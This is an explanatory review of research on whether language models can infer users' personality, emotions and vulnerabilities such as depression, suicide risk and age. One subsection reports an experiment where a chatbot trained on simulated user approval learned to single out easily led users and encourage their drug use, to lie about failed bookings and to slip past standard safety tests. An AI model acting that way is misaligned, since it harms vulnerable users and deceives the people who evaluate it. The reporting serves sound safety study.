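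GPT-4 was better at ranking people than at scoring them correctly. Across all the conditions, it rated people about 1.5 points lower on neuroticism and 1.2 points lower on extraversion than they rated themselves on the five-point scale. A company can still use these ratings to find its most anxious users, but not to tell a user how anxious they are.

### Asking twenty questions

Matšenas and colleagues gave the chatbot a script. Their 33 participants each had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait, and then completed the IPIP-50. One conversation began by asking whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Another asked about a recent mistake and how the person had handled it. The chatbot could ask follow-up questions until it had enough information or the user had sent ten messages. A second model then read each participant's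 20 transcripts and estimated their scores.

The correlations were 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. These are similar to the assessment chatbot's results, but 33 people is a very small sample, so the 95% interval around 0.38 runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.64.

Matšenas and colleagues also describe the two methods as statistically equivalent for three of the traits, because the average scores didn't differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference, as they concede for conscientiousness. Participants rated the accuracy of both sets of results at about 4 out of 5, but this is weak evidence of validity, since people can find a profile convincing even when it's wrong.

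A question about phoning a friend is much like a questionnaire item in a friendlier tone. Someone who replies that they always want to be alone has more or less said they are introverted, so the model has little left to infer. This makes a correlation of 0.58 less surprising, and it means the result is little evidence of what a model can infer from a request to fix a spreadsheet.

### Long interviews, weak predictions

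A much larger study, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), found almost no evidence that models could infer personality. It used 555 recorded interviews with American adults, 518 of whom had complete BFI-10 scores. The participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or traumatic event, and first-year students. They described the previous day and then answered questions on topics such as stress, coping and frightening or happy events. The interviews averaged nearly 3,000 words.

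The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and two 70-billion-parameter models, one from Meta and one from DeepSeek. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and many were near zero or negative. When GPT-4.1 mini scored the same interviews again, it gave nearly the same scores, so its errors were consistent rather than random.

One version of the prompt asked the models to reason step by step, finding relevant cues and considering what they implied before giving a score. This didn't consistently improve accuracy, and the models agreed with one another less than they did without it. The written reasoning was often based on striking but misleading details.

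The model gave one participant 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but the person's own score was 2.0. The participant had spent the week going to recruitment events, joining group activities and seeing friends, and the model wrongly treated this as their usual behavior. The week may have been unusually sociable, or the person may have disliked all of it.

In their 2026 follow-up, Zhu and colleagues again found that simply asking GPT-5 mini to infer personality produced weak results. The best correlation was 0.158. They then trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation rose to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but it remained slightly negative for openness.

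The correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness is remarkably high given a ceiling of about 0.83, but it may reflect differences between groups of interviewees. The interviews came from five earlier studies that asked different questions, and the correlations pool all five. If firefighters had a higher average score than trauma patients, say, a trained model could do well by recognising a firefighter and guessing the firefighters' average. A sample-size test with a simpler trained model is consistent with this explanation. Its correlation for conscientiousness was 0.58 after training on 82 people, and it got worse as the researchers added more. A model needs few examples to recognise a group, but should need many to learn how personality affects speech. Zhu and colleagues suggest that untuned settings in the simpler model may have contributed to the result. Testing the models within a single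 group would help to show whether they are inferring personality or recognising groups.

### Why the studies disagree

The difference in questionnaires explains part of the gap. If the BFI-2 has a reliability of 0.85, the assessment chatbot's correlation of 0.44 implies a correlation of 0.48 with the true trait. The same guesses scored against the BFI-10 would have had a correlation of between 0.31 and 0.40, which is noticeably lower but still well above zero.

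Predictions can also be weak when they are compared with a good questionnaire. Yang and Li showed a picture of numbered characters to 374 people at workplace training sessions in China. The participants said aloud which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which ones they liked most and least. The best of four scoring methods had a mean correlation of only 0.26 with the BFI-2 questionnaire. Extraversion was the easiest trait to predict and openness the hardest, perhaps because the task gave people few chances to show curiosity or imagination. Participants may also have hidden their neuroticism, since people at work training have good reason to appear calm.

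The amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the interviews were probably far longer than the users' side of a 15-turn chat. Length matters up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words they reached 0.22, and using the full interviews didn't raise them further.

The topic of conversation seems to matter most. The assessment chatbot asked about the user as a person, while the interviewers asked about particular events, some of them extreme. A firefighter's account of a terrible night contains a lot of emotion but perhaps little about how that firefighter usually behaves. The comparison is imperfect because Zhu and colleagues also removed punctuation and most function words in their 2025 study, which removed some of the evidence of style. However, their 2026 prompts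 used the transcripts in conversational form, and the results were still weak.

Models can sometimes infer personality without direct questions. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score people who either said whatever came into their heads or kept daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with the participants' own at least as well as friends' and relatives' ratings typically do in other studies, and averaging the seven models worked best. The models' scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. The participants weren't asked to describe their personalities, but they talked largely about themselves, and the diaries covered several days, so one unusual day counted for less.

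The University of Michigan's news release about this research, *Say what's on your mind*, overstates the results by claiming that AI often matched people's own ratings better than friends or family did. The study of just over 160 people didn't test this comparison, as the release itself says further down. The figures for friends and family came from earlier work.

Some of the error may come from the texts rather than from how well models read them. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares several ways of scoring written answers. Scores from simply asking a language model agreed least with people's self-reports, and scores from specially trained models agreed most. Models trained instead to predict how human readers would rate the answers reached an average correlation of 0.83 with those ratings. A model can evidently learn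 what impression a text makes. Inferring the writer's actual personality is harder, because a text can give a wrong impression that would mislead a human reader too.

Human and AI readers can form different impressions of the same person. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, a news release from November 2026, describes an experiment in which ten people and six chatbots read self-descriptions by 70 people. The chatbots tended to rate the writers higher on openness and self-esteem than the human readers did. This comparison doesn't establish which group's ratings were closer to the writers' own scores.

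### From a correlation to a correct guess

Suppose a model sorts people into the more extraverted half of the population and the less extraverted half. If its ratings and the questionnaire scores are both normally distributed and have a correlation of r, the chance that it puts someone in the correct half is:

0.5 + arcsin(r) / π

The formula comes from geometry. Two such scores behave like the position of a random point measured along two lines that cross at an angle of arccos(r). The point falls on opposite sides of the median on the two lines only if it lies in one of two wedges, which together take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula. The model is right half the time at a correlation of 0, where the lines are at right angles, and always right at a correlation of 1, where they coincide.

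The same assumptions also give the accuracy for people whom the model rates as especially extraverted:

| Correlation | Closest condition in the study by Peters and colleagues | Correct half, everyone | Truly in the upper half, among the 10% rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Assistant, used freely | 53.5% | 58% |
| 0.25 | Acquaintance, making conversation | 58.0% | 67% |
| 0.44 | Assessment | 64.5% | 80% |

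Even the result in the bottom row is poor for judging an individual. The model puts more than a third of people in the wrong half, and knowing its rating narrows the plausible range of a person's scores by only about 10%. An employer who used these ratings to reject applicants would turn away many people for a trait they don't have. At 0.11, the ratings would be little better than chance.

A campaign can tolerate far more mistakes. It might send two versions of an advertisement, one for each half, to ten million people. With a correlation of 0.44, 1.45 million more people would receive the intended version than if the versions were assigned at random. With a correlation of 0.11, 350,000 more would. The benefit depends on how much more persuasive the intended version is. If it persuades 11 people in every thousand and the other version persuades 10, the campaign persuades an extra 1,450 people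 at the higher correlation and 350 at the lower one. Those gains are small for ten million messages, though they could matter in a very close election.

The campaign can also skip users the model is unsure about. If the correlation is 0.44 and it contacts only the tenth of users with the highest ratings, 80% of them will be in the more extraverted half. A campaign that runs the chatbot can also give it hidden instructions. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, a short paragraph of these raised the correlation from 0.11, for a plain assistant, to 0.44, and users liked the chatbot better with them. Peters and colleagues recommend that operators tell people when they are talking to a machine and what it has inferred about them.

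## Emotion: tests against outside annotators and against speakers' own reports

Because a mood can change during a conversation, researchers usually test emotion inference one turn at a time. They give the model a dialogue up to some point and ask it to pick the latest speaker's emotion from a fixed list, often anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. They usually count the answer as correct if it matches the label outside annotators chose.

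### Who labels the emotions

Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2018) built one standard dataset, *MELD*, from the sitcom *Friends*. Three graduate students watched and labelled about 13,000 lines, and the researchers kept the majority label for each. Another standard dataset, IEMOCAP, contains about 12 hours of scripted and improvised dialogue between ten actors, according to *Beyond Text* (2026). The characters in *Friends* are fictional and have no feelings beyond those an audience sees in them, so outside annotators are about as good a reference as possible. They are a weaker reference for real people, such as the Reddit users in *GoEmotions* by Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020). For that dataset, 82 English speakers in India labelled 58,009 single comments with 27 emotions or "neutral", without seeing the author or the forum.

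Annotators often disagree. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which discounts the matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators for MELD, who labelled lines from *Friends* with the video, reached a kappa of 0.43. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Two annotators would get the same value if they agreed on 60% of lines and chance alone would give 30% (0.3 / 0.7). An earlier team that labelled *Friends* from transcripts reached 0.34. Seeing the actors probably helped MELD's annotators, but the earlier annotators were crowd workers, who may have taken less care. Even with the video, "Or, call an ambulance" got one vote each for anger, surprise and neutral.

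In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues had four people relabel 200 turns from each of four dialogue datasets and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. They found strong agreement in only 35% of cases, mostly on neutral turns. Their kappas for MELD and IEMOCAP were 0.43 and 0.27, the same as *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports for the original annotators. In one of the datasets, the contested turns tended to contain no emotion word and to have either an unclear purpose or several purposes.

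### How closely models match the annotators

The scores below are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each emotion, weighted by how common the emotion is. Ben Khalifa and colleagues prompted four open models with the dialogue so far. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that was trained on each dataset and also uses the recordings. The "always neutral" scores follow from the share of neutral turns.

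| Dataset | Agreement among people (kappa) | Always "neutral" | Four prompted models | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.53–0.63 | 0.70 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.27 | 0.09 | – | 0.77 |
| DailyDialog (everyday conversations) | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.63–0.77 | – |
| EmoryNLP (*Friends*, different emotions) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.32–0.39 | – |

Kappa and F1 are different scales, so the table can't be used to compare models with people. The 0.77 on DailyDialog is less impressive than it looks, because about 83% of the turns there are neutral and a program that labelled every turn neutral would score almost the same. The models do detect some anger and happiness, but they are poor at rare emotions. *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that a trained system had an F1 of 0.81 for neutral lines in MELD and 0.31 for fear. CLEAR scored 0.40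 for fear, on a test set with only 50 fearful lines.

Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Ben Khalifa and colleagues rescored eight models on the relabelled turns, accepting any emotion that at least one of the five labels named. Accuracy on MELD then ranged from 79% to 93%. But this rule is very forgiving. If the five labels name three of the seven emotions, a random guess is right 43% of the time, and "neutral" will often be one of the three.

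Comparing the whole spread of opinion is fairer. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models to label 2,000 GoEmotions comments 40 times each. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between the models' answers and the annotators' was 0.45 to 0.59. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model trained on GoEmotions, came closer, at 0.30, but it had learned these particular annotators' habits and may have already seen some of the 2,000 comments.

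The prompted models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, and worst on approval and realisation, which depend on context. Their answers varied only slightly more where people disagreed (a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24), so getting the same answer from a model 40 times is not much evidence that the emotion is obvious.

### One message, three readings

The bus passenger in the opening example replied to the chatbot's calmer draft with "hm no, put the rude bit back." An annotator would probably label the message angry, since the bus has failed to turn up three times in a week and the passenger insists on being rude about it. A model might label it neutral, because it is an editing instruction with no emotion word. The passenger might report amusement, having calmed down a while ago and come to like the insult.

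All three answers are reasonable. But if most annotators choose anger, anger is counted as correct, and a model that learns to give that answer will score better while still being wrong about the passenger. A chatbot acting on that answer might try to soothe someone who is enjoying themselves.

*Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes an experiment in which Troiano and colleagues asked people to write about an event that had caused a particular emotion and to rate how they had seen the event, including how much control they had over it. Other people then read the descriptions and tried to infer the emotion and the ratings. One writer described organising an aunt's funeral service. Most readers inferred sadness, which goes with having little control, but the writer had felt proud of organising it.

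### Testing against the writer's own report

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) measures how often this kind of misreading occurs. The researchers collected 7,200 social media posts, each with text and an image, from 1,101 people who had written them after an emotional event. These people labelled their own emotions, and three readers tried to reconstruct the labels for each of 1,440 posts.

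Readers agreed with one another more (F1 of 0.57) than with the author (0.47). The gap was widest for joy (0.82 and 0.58), evidently because readers share ideas about what a joyful post looks like that authors don't always follow. Taking a majority vote among readers raised agreement with the author only to 0.48, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most readers make. A small prompted model scored 0.49, and a model trained on other authors' labels scored 0.51.

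An earlier paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), found similar results. Readers scored 0.15 and a trained model scored 0.18 at identifying the exact emotion that writers had chosen for their own posts. With broader categories, the scores rose to 0.38 and 0.40. So models seem to do this task at least as well as strangers, who do it poorly.

The clearest measurement of the drop comes from a study of speech, *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026). The researchers trained models on podcasts that outsiders had rated for valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited), then tested them on 273 monologues by people who had rated their own feelings immediately after speaking. They measured agreement using concordance correlation, which works like an ordinary correlation but also falls if the models' ratings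 are consistently too high or too low.

| What the model predicted | Scored against outsiders' ratings | Scored against the speakers' own |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, from the audio | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the transcript | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The model could tell how excited people sounded, but its predictions were almost unrelated to how excited they said they felt. Human annotators did no better. Their ratings had a concordance with the speakers' own of −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence. Some of the mismatch may arise because annotators rated segments of about 12 seconds, while speakers gave one rating for two minutes of speech. But averaging the model's predictions over each monologue still left the concordance for activation at about zero. A prompted language model, gpt-oss-20B, did about as well as the trained models, with a concordance of 0.04 for activation and 0.34 for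 valence.

In IEMOCAP the two kinds of rating agree much better, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. But the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so to some extent they were also judging a performance from the outside.

El-Tawil and colleagues found that valence was easy to predict when a passage was highly significant to the speaker, as rated by gpt-oss-20B on a scale from 1 to 5. For passages rated 5, the model's valence predictions reached correlations of 0.8 on the monologues and 0.7 on IEMOCAP, but they were close to useless on monologues rated 1 or 2. The researchers argue that people show their feelings more openly when something matters to them. There may also be a statistical reason, since significant events such as weddings and bereavements differ more in valence than everyday topics do, and correlations are higher when the cases differ more.

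None of these people were talking to a chatbot. Researchers have rarely compared a chatbot's reading of a user's emotions with what the user reported during the chat, and small samples limit what such comparisons can show. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) collected 20 users' reports of their emotions before and after conversations with an agent. In the second round, the agent aimed to connect with happiness in every conversation. Because happiness was the most common report afterwards, an agent that always answered "happy" would score well on such a test.

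### What text leaves out, and what a longer conversation adds

Typed messages don't convey tone of voice or facial expression. Poria and colleagues give the example of "Great, now he is waving back", which looks cheerful in writing, but on screen the speaker frowns and uses a flat tone, and the label is disgust. About 42% of the lines in the MELD dataset have fewer than five words, and a "yeah" or "okay" can go with almost any emotion.

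How much the voice adds depends on the material. In *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026), the language model Gemma 3 had an F1 of 0.54 on IEMOCAP from the words alone, against 0.77 for the best model given the speech. (These scores weight all emotions equally, so they aren't comparable with the earlier table.) On MELD, which is taken from a sitcom, text did better than speech, at 0.47 against 0.43, perhaps because the writers put so much of the emotion into the lines. Leaving out the voice hurts most when rating activation, or how worked up the speaker is. On the monologues that El-Tawil and colleagues used, transcripts gave a concordance of only 0.11 with outsiders' activation ratings, compared with 0.48 for audio. A chatbot that receives only text may therefore detect that a user is unhappy but not how worked up they are.

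Writers can also hide a feeling or express it ironically. Li and colleagues point out that "I love morning classes" could be sincere or a complaint. They found that many of the posts that readers and models misjudged most badly had emotional wording, although the writers had labelled them "neutral". Others were replies separated from the original discussion.

Earlier turns can resolve some of this, but *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) found that extra context stopped helping after 10 to 30 turns on IEMOCAP, where dialogues average 89 turns, and almost immediately on MELD, where they average about 10. A model also can't simply assume that a mood will continue. In MELD's test set of 2,610 lines, speakers changed emotion between one of their own lines and their next 1,003 times.

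A long history could also help by showing how someone normally writes. "Fine." may be a bad sign from a person who usually sends long messages with emoji, but may mean nothing from someone who is always brief. The standard tests supply one dialogue at a time, so they can't measure how much this comparison helps.

### Errors that depend on dialect and background

Annotators understand people like themselves somewhat better. When Li and colleagues matched annotators to authors by age group, gender and race, the annotators' F1 was 0.32, against 0.28 for annotators who differed from the author on at least two of these. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race improved their results by a statistically detectable amount, but too little to matter in practice.

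Dialect makes a much larger difference. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English. For those tweets, they used only the judgements of three African American annotators who speak the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in more standard English and in 60% of those in the dialect. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for tweets in the dialect, where it also missed joy four times as often.

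The choice of annotators doesn't seem to explain the false anger, because the African American annotators generally found more anger in the tweets than the others did. Swearing probably explains some of it. It affected the labels from the models and from annotators outside the community more than the labels from annotators within it, even when the usage was routine in the dialect, such as "I divorced his ass". The sample is small, and a single person labelled about a quarter of the dialect tweets. The people who wrote the tweets never reported their own feelings, so the study measures how far the models' labels differ from those of readers who know the dialect. In the full set of 2.7 million tweets, predicted anger was also higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). A company or city using such a classifier to map public mood would conclude that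 these neighbourhoods were angrier, when part of the difference may only be in how people there write.

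## Vulnerability: clinical comparisons, simulated users and screening in deployed chatbots

Some users are more likely to come to harm in a conversation with a chatbot. They may have a mental illness, be thinking about suicide, be very young, depend on the chatbot emotionally, or be easy to mislead. These attributes don't always go together. For example, a 14-year-old may be cheerful, and a depressed adult may be very hard to mislead.

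Different kinds of vulnerability also need different kinds of ground truth. A date of birth shows whether someone is a child, but identifying depression takes a questionnaire or a clinician, and measuring how easily a person is misled requires trying to mislead them. No single test covers vulnerability, and good results for one kind are weak evidence about the others.

### Depression in recorded interviews

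Researchers have most often tested depression detection on DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews. In these, an animated interviewer called Ellie, controlled by a human operator, talked to people who had filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) describes the set as small and noisy, and its labels as screening scores, not diagnoses.

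Studies using DAIC-WOZ usually report an AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person above the questionnaire's cutoff than to a random person below it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Like a correlation, the AUC doesn't change if every score is off by the same amount, so a model can rank people well and still call nearly all of them depressed.

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, scored the same interviews with 880 "raters", made by combining 11 open models with five wordings of the request, two versions of the transcript, two ways of reading the model's answer and four ways of scoring. The raters' median AUC was a respectable 0.75, but the share of people they flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, while 30% had scored 10 or more on the questionnaire.

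Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC in their typical set-ups (0.81 and 0.80). But in a group of 100 people, 30 of them above the cutoff, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Two randomly chosen raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 gave opposite verdicts on 40% of the participants. When Lin reversed the answer labels, so that "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points.

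A clinic could correct some of this by giving the questionnaire to a few of its own patients and adjusting the model's cutoff. When Lin did this with 40 participants, average accuracy on the others rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. But labeling everyone healthy would have been about 70% accurate. Larger models ranked people better but placed the cutoff no better, so a stronger model would probably still need local adjustment.

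The raters may also have picked up general distress. Only 4% of them tracked depression scores significantly more closely than scores for post-traumatic stress. But scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 in this group, so the raters had little chance to distinguish the conditions from the interviews.

### Depression in chats and posts

An interview about someone's wellbeing is very different from an ordinary chat. The evidence closest to ordinary chat comes from Ash, a chatbot that offers mental health support. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) used data from 3,953 people who had completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire before their first conversation. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B to predict each person's score from the first week of messages, then tested it on 422 people who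 were not in the training data.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the PHQ-9 questionnaire and an AUC of 0.88. The correlation is much higher than the 0.29 to 0.39 that Tieleman and colleagues cite for Facebook posts and text messages. Some of the difference must come from disclosure, since people tell a mental health app that they can't sleep and feel worthless, and the questionnaire covers both.

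Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of affected people whom a screening test flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag. At the usual cutoff of 10, the Ash model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%. Its accuracy was roughly 86%, compared with 80% for flagging everyone, because about 80% of the people in the test were above the cutoff.

Its estimates were also too close to the middle of the scale. It placed only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms in the minimal range, and it identified only 40% of the severe cases. Its average error was 4 points, and clinicians generally regard a change of 5 points as meaningful, so it could easily miss a real decline in one user.

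Some of these apparent errors may come from inaccurate questionnaire answers. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 750 of the conversations and found that 10% directly contradicted the person's PHQ-9 answers, as did 33% of those from people who had reported minimal symptoms. All seven researchers work for and hold shares in Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. A model could also perform well on average but poorly for some groups. Tieleman and colleagues cite a model trained on White participants' Facebook posts, whose predictions had a correlation with depression scores of 0.39 for White participants and 0.13 for Black participants.

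Public posts can be enough to detect depression when there are many of them. eRisk, a yearly competition on detecting mental health risks online, gave its 2025 entrants the Reddit discussions of 102 users with depression and 807 without. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* that the programs received each user's threads in order, including other people's comments, and could raise an alert at any point but never withdraw it. The best program found 94% of the depressed users, typically after eight posts or comments, and 77% of its alerts were correct. Every program from two of the twelve teams found all the depressed users, but only 11% of its alerts were correct, the same result as flagging everyone.

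One task in the 2026 competition used 20 personas played by a language model. Entrants had to interview each persona without asking directly about depression, then estimate its score on the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) reports that the two leading teams' best entries were off by about 5 to 6 points on average, and that each put 55% of the personas in the correct severity band, out of four. One persona had a true score of 6, in the minimal range, but Gong and Guecha's two systems gave it 28 and 20, both in the moderate range.

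Their account also gives a reason to be careful with simulated patients. When they asked one persona in two separate sessions whether it had been harder on itself than usual, it said no the first time and yes the second. Real people are inconsistent too, but a persona has no actual condition for an interviewer to discover.

A chatbot would often need to know when someone is getting worse, as well as whether they are depressed. In 2026, CLPsych, a workshop on language and clinical psychology, ran a competition in which programs searched people's social media histories for sudden switches and gradual escalations in their mental state. *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (2026) reports that the best entry had an F1 of 0.60, averaged over the categories. The eRisk winner reached 0.85 on the easier question of whether a user was depressed, although the two competitions used different data and scored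 entries differently.

### Recognising suicidal thoughts

Recognising that someone has expressed suicidal thoughts is a separate ability from predicting whether they will later attempt suicide. *K-Bench* (2026), a set of test conversations about mental health, covers only recognition. It checks whether a model notices the risk a person expresses, asks relevant questions and responds in proportion. Its results support using the leading models to identify concerns for human review. Extra reasoning didn't improve the models' average performance on risk, and 20 turns were sometimes too few, especially when several risks emerged in one conversation.

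The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* compares four studies of older models and finds that they agreed reasonably well with clinical standards when suicide risk was very high or very low, but not in between. In a study of cases involving military veterans, however, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. These models are now well out of date, so newer ones may not make the same errors.

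Suicidal thinking also seems harder to detect than some other dangers. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on short case descriptions based on participants' own experiences. Both were good at identifying the type of risk, but they did worse on suicidality than on partner violence or substance misuse. This may be because people can describe violence and drug use as events, while a suicidal thought may appear only as a remark about being tired of everything.

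### Users who are easy to manipulate

None of these studies tested whether a model would infer a vulnerability for its own purposes, without being asked. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) created a situation in which this would be rewarded. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on approval from simulated users.

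In one set of conversations, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations, such as a user being tempted to take drugs again. Another copy of Llama played the user and gave feedback on the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more of the replies that got positive feedback and fewer of those that got negative feedback, and repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot.

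At first, every user wanted to do something harmful and approved of being encouraged, and the chatbot soon learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would reward such encouragement. Background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The other users rewarded good advice, and their background text implied that they made their own decisions.

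Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. In a group of 100 users, encouraging drug use with everyone would please two and annoy 98, while never encouraging it would please only the 98. The chatbot can please all 100 only by telling the two groups apart, so training rewards it for detecting who is easily led.

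Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change. With 2% of users gameable, the model's scores were no different from before training, because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a flight-booking task, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, training with this filter led it to talk customers out of booking.

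The experiment can't show how many real users are gameable, because the researchers set the share at 2%. It also made the inference easy, because the simulated users came with written character descriptions, which real users don't. In the therapy setting, the chatbot replied only once, so it didn't have to infer the user's character gradually. The result still held when the background text didn't describe the gameable users as gullible. This suggests that any consistent cue would be enough, but the experiment doesn't show whether real conversations contain one.

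Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. That supports the claim that models learn to exploit people's mistakes, but it doesn't show that they single out vulnerable people, because a model normally has no information about the evaluator who will judge its answer.

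### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Companies that run chatbots have far more relevant conversations than any researcher. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of three problems in a given week:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Per million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
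| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit indicators, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

OpenAI makes these estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and measuring real traffic against them. The results are counts of what people typed, so they leave out a suicidal person who asks only for a recipe and may include a healthy person whose wording resembles a crisis. Emotional reliance is especially hard to judge this way because it depends on whether ChatGPT is displacing the user's relationships and obligations, which are mostly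 outside the chat. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially as its methods improve, and its post doesn't report the detection system's precision or recall.

Detection already changes the responses users receive. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through its answer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe it was.

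Anthropic runs a small separate model on Claude.ai that scans conversations for suicide and self-harm. When it detects a possible problem, the user sees a banner with helplines and other sources of human support. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* says the detector also responds to fictional scenarios about suicide, so someone writing fiction may see the banner too.

The measurements in that post cover Claude's replies, not how many vulnerable users the detector finds. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, and refused 0.075% of harmless requests on related subjects. In longer test conversations, where the risk could emerge gradually, it responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. These results are indirect evidence that the model detects danger, since it has to recognize some of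 the danger in a suicidal message to reply appropriately. But a model could also score well by responding gently to everyone who mentions suicide.

### Guessing who is under 18

Age is the only form of vulnerability discussed here that has a clear answer, but companies have to guess it because children can enter a false date of birth. OpenAI started using age prediction across ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists as signals the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. The system therefore relies on much more than the writing tested in the studies of bloggers and Reddit users.

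ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play if its age-prediction system estimates that a user is under 18 or if the estimate is uncertain. Restricting the uncertain cases covers more children but also misclassifies more adults. This fits OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which puts teenagers' safety before privacy and freedom when the three conflict. Adults have been placed in the teenage version, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported. They can leave it by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

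Errors are easier to notice when the system mistakes an adult for a teenager. OpenAI emails users when it moves their accounts into the teenage version, and an adult who loses access to something can complain. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to report it. OpenAI's two descriptions of the working system give no rate for either error. The blog studies can't provide substitute rates, because the standard collection of blogs they use has no 18-year-olds, the adults whom such a system is most likely to take for 17.

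Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18. Its detectors flag an account for review when the user says in a conversation that they are younger. Anthropic says it is also developing a detector for subtler signs, which would have to infer age rather than rely on users disclosing it.

### One million users, 1,500 of them at risk

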